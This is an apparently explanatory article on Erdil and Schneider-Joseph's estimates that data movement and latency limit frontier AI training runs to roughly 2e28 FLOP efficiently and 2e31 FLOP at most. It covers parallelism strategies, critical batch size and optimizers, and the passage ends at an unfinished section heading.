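# Data movement limits on frontier AI training: Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate of a ceiling near 2e28 FLOP

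## What does the paper claim, and how is a large model trained across many chips?

In November 2024 Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, and David Schneider-Joseph published a theoretical model of how large a single AI training run can get. Developers train large language models on thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run. Adding chips to a run of a given size leaves each chip with less arithmetic to do per byte it moves, until the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wanted to know at what scale this happens with the algorithms and hardware of 2024, and what progress in either could raise that scale.

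Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's best guess is that utilization, the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity that a training run actually uses, starts to drop sharply once a three-month run exceeds about 2e28 FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and the size of a run is the total number it performs, so 2e28 FLOP means 2 × 10^28 operations. They also estimate that no number of chips could finish a run of about 2e31 FLOP in three months. The paper's abstract rounds these estimates to "about 10^28" and "10^31".

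A developer willing to pay for poorly utilized hardware could train past 2e28 FLOP, but no amount of spending would get a run past 2e31 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plain-language companion to the paper, the second limit holds as long as developers keep the logic of ordinary gradient-based training intact. For scale, the largest known run at the time had used around 5e25 FLOP.

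Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better links between chips might raise the limits by at most two orders of magnitude. Larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, could raise them far more if either turns out to work.

### What a training run computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large matrices of weights, the model's parameters, and passes the results (called activations) to the next layer. To train the model, a developer runs a batch of tokens forward through all the layers and measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicted each next token. A backward pass through the same layers then computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in each parameter that would lower the loss. One update of all the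 weights is called a gradient step.

Activations and gradients also make up most of the data the chips send each other. The volume of activations depends on the number of tokens in the batch and the width of the model, while the volume of gradients depends only on the number of parameters (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *The Life of a Token*).

For each token, each parameter is used in one multiply-accumulate in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication and an addition, or two FLOP, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.

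Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that, for a fixed compute budget, parameters (N) and training tokens (D) should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla beat the earlier Gopher across a wide range of tests, using the same compute but a quarter of the parameters and far more data. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became known as the Chinchilla rule. If D is 20N, then 6ND is 120N², so compute grows with the square of model size. According to Epoch AI, a compute-optimal run of 2e28 FLOP would train a model of around 15 trillion parameters.

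The rule only minimises training loss for a given training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Many developers deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run afterwards.

### Why bigger runs need more chips

A developer could in principle reach any total amount of compute by training for longer, but Epoch AI observes that runs rarely exceed six months because their hardware and software go out of date.

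*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) treats this as an optimisation problem. A researcher with a fixed deadline can start early and train for longer, or start late on better hardware. If performance per dollar grows at a rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g. That length was 3.6 years counting hardware progress alone, and 1.2 years with progress in algorithms included. Epoch AI later used newer trend estimates to put the limit at about nine months. The length of frontier runs had been growing 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch expected them to reach the limit around 2027.

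Developers probably don't reason this way. One reply to the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* defends the model as an upper bound, but concedes that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The writer still expected a bound of roughly a year to hold. Either argument limits how long a training run can last, so scaling further requires faster chips or more of them.

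Developers have scaled up training mainly by using more chips. The original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours. Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 GPUs and about two months. In November 2026, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues reported in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* that they had trained a two-trillion-parameter model at NVIDIA on 12,288 GPUs of a recent type, at 1.3e19 FLOP per second. Three months at that speed comes to about 1e26 FLOP. Reaching the 2e28 ceiling in the same three months would take about 200 times the throughput.

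### Bandwidth and latency

*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, defines the goal of scaling as increasing throughput in proportion to the number of chips. The hardware's limited bandwidth and its latency make this harder. Bandwidth is how much data a memory or a network link can move per second. Latency is the minimum time an operation or message takes, however little data it involves.

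Bandwidth matters inside a single chip as well as between chips. A GPU has to read matrices from its memory before it can multiply them. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP but only about 3d² memory reads and writes, so with large matrices the arithmetic takes longer than the memory access, and the chip can fetch the next data while it computes. When the matrices are cut into small enough pieces, the memory access takes longer than the arithmetic. Spreading a run over more chips means cutting the work into smaller pieces, so this problem gets worse with scale.

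Latency hardly matters today. A message over InfiniBand, a common network between servers, takes on the order of one microsecond, and a combined exchange among the eight GPUs in one server takes about ten microseconds. But a typical matrix multiplication in a current run lasts a millisecond or more.

### Four ways to divide the work

Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, is a good example because its developers published the details. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes training it on 3.5 trillion tokens, close to the Chinchilla ratio, with up to 4,096 GPUs. Very fast links joined the GPUs in groups of eight, called nodes. Each full batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens.

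Data parallelism splits the batch among copies of the model. The Falcon team kept 64 copies, and each processed 32 of the 2,048 sequences in the batch. The copies work independently until the end of the step, when they have to average their gradients so that all of them make the same update. They do this only once per step, but each Falcon GPU held about 2.8 billion of the weights and had to combine around 5.6 gigabytes of gradients with its counterparts in the other 63 copies. Plain data parallelism also requires each copy to fit on a single device, and a model this large does not fit. A variant called fully sharded data parallelism stores the weights in pieces and collects them whenever a layer needs them, but this adds traffic. This variant scaled poorly on Falcon's rented cloud network, so the team combined data parallelism with two other methods.

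In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers. Falcon-180B has 80 layers, which its developers divided into eight stages of ten. Each stage sends activations to the next on the forward pass, and gradients return on the backward pass. These transfers are modest in size. At two bytes per number, the activations for one Falcon sequence take up about 60 megabytes at each boundary between stages.

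If a whole batch moved through an eight-stage pipeline in one piece, seven stages would be idle at any moment. Developers therefore split the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle fraction under a simple schedule is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m), so 32 microbatches reduce it to about 18% for eight stages. More complex schedules can remove almost all the idle time, but they still need enough microbatches to fill the pipeline, and splitting a batch into smaller microbatches makes the matrices smaller.

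Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices within each layer, eight ways in Falcon's case. Each GPU computes part of every result, and after every one or two multiplications the GPUs have to combine their parts before any of them can continue. Tensor parallelism therefore requires more frequent communication than any other method. Fan and colleagues note that this communication is also hard to overlap with computation, because it depends on the multiplication just finished. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a node, which is why Falcon's degree of eight matches the eight GPUs in each of its nodes.

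Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which replace part of each layer with several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to one or a few of them. Different GPUs hold different experts, so in each such layer the tokens' activations travel to the right GPU and the results travel back. Falcon-180B could not use expert parallelism because it is a dense model, meaning it has no experts. A.X K1, a more recent model, does use it. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), its developers combined 8-way expert parallelism with a 16-stage pipeline and skipped tensor parallelism because the model fitted in memory without it. Throughput under their network conditions was lower than planned, so they increased the number of GPUs from 1,024 to 1,536 partway through training to stay on schedule.

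### Why developers combine them

Falcon's three degrees multiply: 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Suppose the team had instead tried to reach 4,096 with data parallelism alone. By the cost formula in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, data parallelism moves about 2N numbers per gradient step for every copy beyond the first. For 64 copies of Falcon-180B that is 23 trillion numbers per step, and for 4,096 copies nearly 1,500 trillion. The tensor and pipeline splits add roughly 200 trillion by the same paper's formulas, so the mixed arrangement moves about a sixth as much in total, and most of that stays on the fast links inside nodes. (Pure data parallelism would have failed anyway, with twice as many copies as sequences.)

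Combining the methods makes traffic per GPU grow more slowly than using any one alone, because each method's traffic grows at most in proportion to its own degree, while the number of GPUs is the product of all the degrees. At high degrees, tensor parallelism has the further advantage that it can split a matrix along both dimensions, so its traffic grows only with the square root of its degree. If network traffic were the only concern, the best way to expand a very large cluster 16-fold would be to double the data and pipeline degrees and quadruple the tensor degree. Traffic per GPU would still rise as the cluster grew.

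### The critical batch size

Data and pipeline parallelism both split the batch, so a larger batch lets developers use more of both. It also means fewer gradient steps for the same number of tokens. Developers limit batch size because, past some point, adding tokens to a batch improves the model very little.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain why. The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the true gradient, the one a developer would get by averaging over all possible data. With a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the useful progress per step. With a very large batch the estimate is already close to the truth, any two batches would give almost the same answer, and doubling wastes computation. They derive the best achievable reduction in loss from one step at batch size b as

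ΔL(b) = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

where ΔL_max is the reduction from a perfect, noise-free gradient and b_noise, the "noise scale", measures how large the variation between examples is relative to the gradient itself. At a tenth of the noise scale a step achieves 9% of the maximum. At the noise scale it achieves half, and at ten times the noise scale 91%, so that last tenfold increase in computation does not even double the progress.

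The critical batch size is at the bend in this curve, beyond which larger batches save few further steps. In the theory, it roughly equals the noise scale. A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum amount of data.

The derivation relies on assumptions that McCandlish and colleagues themselves call unfounded, but it predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude on eight tasks, from image recognition to the video game Dota 2. They also found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls, and that it depends on model size mainly because larger models reach lower losses. Batches can therefore grow during a run, and Almazrouei and colleagues gradually increased Falcon-180B's batch size over the first 100 billion tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's results depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows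 from one generation of models to the next, which is much less certain.

### What more chips cannot speed up

All four methods divide work that can happen at the same time, but some of the work in training has to happen in sequence. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, so a batch has to go through all the layers in order and then back again. Each gradient step also starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

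In the paper's simplified model, each layer performs two matrix multiplications in sequence in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. For Falcon-180B's 80 layers, that makes 320 per step, and training on 3.5 trillion tokens in batches of 4.2 million takes about 830,000 steps. The full run therefore requires about 270 million multiplications, each of which can start only after the previous one finishes. For the run to finish in three months, each multiplication could take about 30 milliseconds, which is thousands of times longer than the hardware's latencies. But under the Chinchilla rule, the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as many steps in the same three months unless the batch also grows. Larger models also usually have more layers, which adds more sequential multiplications to each step.

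## Where do the 2e28 and 2e31 figures come from?

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) derive the 2e28 FLOP ceiling, which they call the utilization cliff, from the smallest piece of a matrix multiplication that a chip can work on without waiting for data. The size of this piece determines the largest efficient cluster, which, together with the time limit, determines the largest run. They derive the 2e31 FLOP limit, the latency wall, more simply from the number of multiplications that have to happen one after another.

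### The smallest efficient piece

In the paper's simplified model, each layer consists of two large weight matrices. Tensor parallelism splits both into square blocks of d' by d' weights, and each chip holds one block of each matrix. Data and pipeline parallelism split the batch, so a chip multiplies a block by only b' tokens at a time, a group that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call a nanobatch. Multiplying one block by one nanobatch takes d'²b' multiply-accumulates (MACs).

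The network determines how large d' has to be. For each nanobatch, a chip performs two multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, or 6d'²b' MAC in total. It also takes part in four exchanges with chips that hold other blocks of the same matrix, and receives about 2d'b' numbers in each. If the chip performs C MAC per second and its network link delivers B_net numbers per second, arithmetic and communication take equally long when

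6d'²b' / C = 8d'b' / B_net, so d' = 4C / (3·B_net).

The nanobatch size cancels out, so with blocks smaller than this, the chip waits for the network no matter how many tokens it handles at once.

Memory bandwidth determines b'. In the backward pass, the chip keeps a running total of the gradient for every weight in its block. For each nanobatch, it must read d'² numbers from memory and write d'² back while performing d'²b' MAC. If the memory can move B_DRAM numbers per second in each direction, the transfers and the arithmetic take equally long when b' = C / B_DRAM.

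### From one piece to a whole run

Suppose each of the model's L layers has its own pipeline stage. A schedule that eliminates idle time in the pipeline needs about 2L microbatches, and each requires six multiplications on every chip. A gradient step then takes 12L multiplications in a row, each lasting d'²b'/C seconds. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with N parameters needs 20N/b steps at a batch size of b. If the run has to finish in time t, the largest possible model has

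N = (b/L) · C·t / (240·d'²b') parameters.

(Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get the same result by counting the chips in the largest efficient cluster.)

Training a dense model of this size takes 120N² FLOP, or 60N² MAC. In the paper's mixture-of-experts model, each layer has E experts and each token uses one of them, which reduces the cost to 60N²/E. Substituting N gives the size of the largest efficient run:

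T = (1 / 960E) · [(b/L) · C·t / (d'²b')]² MAC.

### Working it out for the H100

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply the formula to a node of eight H100 GPUs as if it were a single chip, because the links between nodes are the slowest part of the system. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling machine-learning infrastructure, gives an H100's speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. Eight H100s perform 3.96e15 MAC per second. The node's network links deliver 2e11 two-byte numbers per second, so d' is 26,400. The node's memory moves 6.7e12 numbers per second in each direction, so b' is 591.

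For the remaining inputs, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a training run of three months, or about 7.9 million seconds. With these values, the largest dense model that can be trained in that time has 12.6 trillion parameters, and training it takes 9.6e27 MAC, or about 2e28 FLOP.

Working backwards shows that this run would use 34 copies of the model, each split into 100 pipeline stages, with each stage spread over about 91 nodes. The total is roughly 300,000 nodes, or 2.5 million GPUs. Each multiplication would take about 104 microseconds and each gradient step an eighth of a second.

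When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so "cliff" is a slightly misleading name for the decline. In the fourth-root case, using 16 times as many GPUs would halve utilization but still give eight times the throughput.

### Why the slower A100 has a higher ceiling

The same calculation gives a higher ceiling, 3e28 FLOP, for the A100, because its successor, the H100, improved bandwidth less than arithmetic speed. Substituting the expressions for d' and b' into the formula shows that the ceiling rises with the fourth power of network bandwidth and the square of memory bandwidth, but falls with the fourth power of arithmetic speed. An H100 node performs 3.2 times as much arithmetic per second as an A100 node, but has only twice the network bandwidth and 2.2 times the memory bandwidth. It therefore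 needs larger pieces to stay busy, and each piece takes longer despite the higher speed (104 microseconds against about 90).

This doesn't make the A100 a better chip for large runs, because reaching its ceiling would take more than ten million GPUs, about four times as many as reaching the H100's.

### The SuperPOD case

NVIDIA also offers the H100 SuperPOD, which extends fast NVLink connections beyond a single node. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink4 NVSwitch at Hot Chips 34* describes it as 32 nodes joined by 18 switches. The SuperPOD raises the bandwidth between nodes 4.5-fold, so d' falls from 26,400 to 5,900 and each layer can spread over about 20 times as many nodes.

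Blocks this small also fit in SRAM, the small, very fast memory on the chip, so the chip no longer has to fetch weights and gradients from main memory for every nanobatch. This lets b' fall to 16, about the minimum that keeps the arithmetic units busy. With these values, the bandwidth formula gives 1e34 FLOP.

But each multiplication would have to finish in about 0.14 microseconds, which is far below what the hardware can do. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the practical minimum, t_L, at 9 microseconds. If no piece can take less time than that, the formula for efficient training becomes

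T = (1 / 960E) · [(b/L) · t / t_L]² MAC,

or 3e30 FLOP for a dense model. Latency, rather than bandwidth, sets the limit for the SuperPOD.

The 3e30 figure assumes that the fast links reach every node that needs them. According to NVIDIA, the switch system connects at most 256 H100s. By the paper's formulas, a 3e30 run would have to spread each layer over about 6,000 nodes to keep the weights in SRAM, so most of the traffic would leave the SuperPOD and travel over slower links. The figure is better read as the limit for a hypothetical cluster with SuperPOD bandwidth throughout.

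### The latency wall

Efficient training keeps every chip busy, which takes 12L sequential multiplications per gradient step. A developer who doesn't care about efficiency can reduce this to 4L, the number that have to wait for one another. Adding chips can't reduce it further. With L = 100 layers and 9 microseconds per multiplication, a gradient step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

About 2.2 billion steps then fit in three months. At 4 million tokens each, they cover nearly 9 quadrillion tokens, enough for a model with a little over 400 trillion parameters under the Chinchilla rule. Training it would take about 2e31 FLOP. This is nine times the latency limit on efficient training, because steps a third as long allow three times as many parameters, and compute grows with the square of model size.

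Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured only half of the 9 microseconds. They timed smaller and smaller matrix multiplications on an A100, using NVIDIA's standard software, and found that the time stopped falling at about 4.5 microseconds. They doubled this to allow for the network, assuming that the latency of an exchange doesn't grow with the number of participants. Epoch AI notes that with a common protocol it grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, although direct connections between all nodes could in principle avoid this.

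Nine microseconds looks low, because an exchange among the eight GPUs of a single server already takes about ten. Adding those ten microseconds to the measured 4.5 would lower the wall to about 9e30 FLOP.

### Epoch's August 2024 estimate

Three months before the paper came out, Epoch AI published a report on whether AI scaling could continue through 2030. It includes another estimate of the latency wall, 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. The range includes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure, but the inputs are very different:

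| Input | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens, the rumoured figure for GPT-4 |
| Length of run | 3 months | up to 9 months |
| Successive multiplications per layer in each step | 4 | 8 |
| Latency per layer in each step | 36 microseconds | 290–440 microseconds |
| Number of layers | 100 | grows with the model, to about 600–960 at these sizes |

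The latency per layer is higher partly because Epoch AI also counted the multiplications in attention, the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another. Most of the remaining increase comes from the network. Epoch AI put the latency of one multiplication and its exchange within a node at 13.7 microseconds. For exchanges between nodes, it used the protocol with logarithmic growth. In its example of a cluster of 300 million H100s, an exchange among 16 nodes raised the total to about 50 microseconds per multiplication, or 400 microseconds per layer.

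A batch 15 times larger and a run three times longer would together allow a model 45 times larger, but the slower and more numerous layers cancel roughly all of that gain. With the batch fixed at 60 million tokens, Epoch AI's range was 2e30 to 2e32 FLOP. When Epoch AI instead assumed that batch size grows with the cube root of model size, which it called speculative, the range was 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

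The overlap between the two estimates is weaker support than it appears, because the August report followed Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis and used their 4.5-microsecond measurement. Epoch AI also expected memory bandwidth to become a problem before latency, as in the paper. It expected shortages of power and chips to limit training before either.

### The full simulator

The formulas leave out a lot, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a simulator. It models how data moves between several levels of memory inside each GPU and across a network with fast links within nodes and slower InfiniBand links between nodes. They also measured how much GPUs slow down when hot and reduced the simulated chips' speeds accordingly.

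For a run of a given size, the simulator sets the model's shape and batch size using scaling rules. It then tries every way of dividing the work across a cluster and picks the fastest. It repeats this for different clusters to find the smallest one that can finish within three months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the end of efficient scaling as the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

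| GPU | Formula, dense | Simulator, dense | Simulator, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1e27 FLOP | 3e27 FLOP | 2e27 FLOP |
| A100 | 3e28 FLOP | 3e28 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP |
| H100 | 2e28 FLOP | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |

The sparse models are mixture-of-experts models. The simulator's results closely match the formula's for dense models, which suggests that the formula captures the main bottlenecks. This match is little evidence that the inputs are right, since both calculations rely on similar assumptions about batch size, depth and data.

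The best way to divide the work depends on the bottleneck. Tensor parallelism does well when memory bandwidth is scarce. Data parallelism does better when network latency is the bottleneck, because it incurs that latency only twice per batch.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, used a public version of the tool to estimate how large a training run would have been possible in 2012 on the GTX 580, the graphics card used to train the image-recognition network AlexNet that year. They estimated that 16 million cards, at a total cost of around $5 billion, could have performed 1e26 FLOP in three months, enough for a model as big as GPT-4. They had to guess some of the card's latencies, but the example shows that developers can do very large training runs on slow chips if the chips' bandwidth is in proportion to their speed.

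### The baseline assumptions

The simulator's results depend on five rules for how a model changes as it grows:

- **Batch size:** b = 2²² · E^(1/2) · (T / 3e23 FLOP)^(1/6) tokens
- **Depth:** L = 0.10056 · (d_model · d_ff)^0.3751 layers, where d_model and d_ff are the two dimensions of a weight matrix
- **Sparsity:** E = 8 · (d_model · d_ff / (4 · 12,288²))^(1/2) experts per layer (1 for dense models)
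- **Shape:** d_ff = 4 · d_model
- **Data:** D = 20N tokens

Where they could, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph chose the constants to match values from known models, such as GPT-3's batch size of about 4 million tokens and GPT-4's reported sparsity factor of 8, but the exponents are harder to justify.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the exponent of 1/6 for batch size from a theoretical argument. As a model's predictions get closer to the true distribution of text, it takes more examples to tell the two apart, and so to work out how the weights should change. They infer that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a better model could eliminate. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, this loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of training compute.

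The depth rule comes from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Across those models, the number of layers grew as the parameter count to the power of 0.27, and this curve fits well (R² of 94.7%). But the curve only describes the shapes they chose, and they didn't test whether other shapes would have worked as well.

The sparsity rules have the least support. The Chinchilla experiments covered only dense models, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say it is unknown how far sparsity allows larger batches. They assume that batch size grows with the square root of E, so b² grows as fast as E and exactly offsets the direct penalty for sparsity in the formula. If sparsity does not allow larger batches at all, the ceiling for sparse models would be much lower.

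The worked example used fixed values for batch size and depth because the formula depends only on their ratio, and the two grow at similar rates. Under the simulator's rules, a dense 2e28 FLOP run would have a batch of about 27 million tokens and nearly 600 layers. This gives about 45,000 tokens per layer, close to the 40,000 in the example.

### How far off could the numbers be?

Some of the simplifications make the limits too high. In the simulator, GPUs never fail, and most communication overlaps with arithmetic. Every expert receives the same number of tokens, whereas real routers can overload some experts and leave others idle. The model also ignores the part of attention that compares tokens with each other. That part takes little arithmetic when sequences are short relative to the network's width, but it can add data movement when a nanobatch is much smaller than a sequence. In the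 H100 example, a nanobatch has 591 tokens, while Falcon-180B's sequences had 2,048. For reasons like these, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real runs to do no better than their model.

The rules for batch size, depth and sparsity could be wrong in either direction, and the formula magnifies any mistake. The ceiling varies with the square of b/L, so if batches could be three times larger at the same depth, the ceiling would be nine times higher. It also varies with the inverse fourth power of d'. If the network delivered only two-thirds of its rated bandwidth, d' would be 1.5 times larger and the ceiling would be about a fifth as high.

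Such errors arise easily, as the depth rule shows. For a dense model at the 2e28 ceiling, the curve fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' models gives about 300 layers, roughly half as many as the simulator's rule. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph attribute the mismatch to attention layers, which their simplified model leaves out. Halving the depth in the formula raises the ceiling fourfold.

A few errors of this size can move the result by one or two orders of magnitude, which is the uncertainty Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give. An error of one order of magnitude would put the cliff between 2e27 and 2e29 FLOP. The latency wall is about as uncertain, because it depends on the squares of b/L and of the 9-microsecond latency.

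## What could push the limits higher?

Both limits rise with the square of the time allowed for the run and with the square of b/L, the batch size divided by the number of layers. Better hardware raises them by letting chips work efficiently on smaller pieces or finish each piece sooner. Epoch AI considers larger batches the most promising way past the limits.

### How fast can batches grow?

The baseline assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that it grows with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47. Under the Chinchilla rule, that is compute to the power of about 0.24. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had earlier fitted a law in which the best batch size grows with compute to the power of 0.33. Applied to a dense run of 2e28 FLOP, the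 three laws give very different batches, and the simulator puts the end of efficient scaling in very different places:

| Law | Exponent on compute | Batch at 2e28 FLOP | End of efficient scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17 | 27 million tokens | 2e28 FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.24 | 105 million tokens | 3e30 FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 0.33 | 530 million tokens | 3e33 FLOP |

Small changes in the exponent matter this much because the gains compound. A larger batch allows a larger run, which has a larger critical batch size, which allows an even larger run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that if b/L grows with compute to the power of α, the formula's original answer must be raised to the power of 1/(1 − 2α). DeepSeek's law makes α about 0.2, so a hardware improvement that would otherwise raise the ceiling tenfold raises it almost 50-fold. Under this law, the latency wall could be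 as high as 3e36 FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider DeepSeek's law rather optimistic, partly because many of the models behind it trained on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence for their law. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss at different batch sizes. They also varied model size and data separately. With the data fixed at 3.1 billion tokens, larger models had almost the same critical batch size. When they trained a 302-million-parameter model on increasing amounts of data, the critical batch size rose about as fast as when model and data grew together.

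In *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chipmaker Cerebras found nearly the same exponent, 0.46, using models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters and a different architecture, dataset and tuning method. They also found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data rather than the loss. This counts against the baseline, which derives its exponent from the loss. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) takes a different approach, fitting a scaling law with separate terms for batch size and number of steps. The law reproduces earlier findings on the critical batch size.

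All of this evidence comes from small runs. One of the largest models that Bergsma and colleagues used had 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on 30 tokens per parameter. That takes about 2e21 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the estimated 2e28 FLOP ceiling.

### Does the growth level off?

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a run. They continued training from checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't worsen the loss. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models looked much alike.

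If that plateau held for much larger runs, the baseline would be too optimistic, because it assumes a batch of 27 million tokens at 2e28 FLOP. A cap of 17 million would roughly halve the ceiling. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve is compatible with the square-root growth that the other two teams found. Their test may also underestimate the plateau, because it covered only 2 billion tokens, or about 120 steps at 17 million tokens per batch. They note that a longer test could give higher estimates.

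They used the measurements to train OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, starting with a batch of 1,024 documents and doubling it twice. This run took 43% fewer steps than one with a constant small batch and reached a slightly lower loss. A third run, which used 4,096 documents throughout, took 75% fewer steps. After a final phase of training, its loss was only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's, so exceeding the critical batch size early in training did little harm.

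The best time to enlarge the batch may be later than this. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) reports that switching to a larger batch late in training gives the lowest loss. Its tests include mixture-of-experts models with about a billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. In its fitted law, the data processed after the switch grows more slowly than the total. Larger runs that followed this schedule would therefore process a larger share of their data at the smaller batch size, and lose some of the time saved by enlarging the batch.

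DeepSeek-V3 provides evidence from a much larger run, which took roughly 3e24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that its batches reached 63 million tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses about one in 18 of them for each token. For a model this sparse, the baseline formula gives a batch of about 26 million tokens, and DeepSeek's own earlier law gives about 30 million. If 63 million was still efficient, the baseline is 2.4 times too low here, and correcting it would raise the ceiling for sparse models about sixfold. However, DeepSeek may have accepted some waste to train faster.

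### A design for 5e28 FLOP

In the same 2025 article, Epoch AI outlines a training run beyond the 2e28 FLOP ceiling. About 51,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks, with 72 GPUs each, would perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The racks would draw a total of 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre.

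The design depends on a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch AI gets by extrapolating the results of Bergsma and colleagues. The law of Zhang and colleagues gives about 280 million tokens for the same amount of data, but most of this gap comes from different definitions of the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues define it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data than the minimum, while Bergsma and colleagues define it as the size at which a run needs twice the minimum. On the usual curve, the second batch size is five times the first, so the two laws roughly agree.

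With batches this large, the run needs only 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. The sites must combine their gradients once per step, which takes about 0.22 seconds and adds less than 5% to the training time. With the baseline formula, the batch would be about 130 million tokens and a step would last under 0.6 seconds, so combining the gradients would add almost 40%.

Epoch AI assumes that developers have already solved the problem Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model, which is coordinating the chips inside each datacentre. Its design is therefore evidence that distance between sites need not stop a 5e28 FLOP run, but not that the chips within each site could exchange data fast enough.

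### Other optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW is the standard choice for language models, and most of the measurements above used it or the closely related Adam. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that other optimizers might tolerate larger batches, and some evidence now supports this.

Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts each update so that it changes a weight matrix by similar amounts in all directions. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), Muon beat AdamW at every batch size on a 320-million-parameter model, and its lead grew with batch size. Smaller batches still gave a lower final loss with both optimizers. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon also beat AdamW on final loss and on downstream tests when the batch grew early in training and stayed large. These comparisons show that Muon is better at large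 batches, but not that its critical batch size grows faster with scale. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) warns against reading the critical batch size off the curves from such comparisons, because the bend in them can be misleading. A constant advantage would still help, because doubling the usable batch at every scale would raise both limits at least fourfold.

Second-order optimizers use the curvature of the loss, or how the gradient changes as the weights change, as well as the gradient itself. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) tests an extreme version called full Gauss-Newton, which reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps with batches of 240 million tokens. SOAP, which approximates curvature with less computation, needed 5.4 times as many steps, and Muon needed 16 times as many. The experiment used batches well past each method's critical size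 to find the smallest possible number of steps. That makes it more relevant to the latency wall, where only the number of steps matters, than to efficient training. Full curvature normally requires too much computation for large models, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that second-order methods will ever be practical at the frontier.

### Fewer layers

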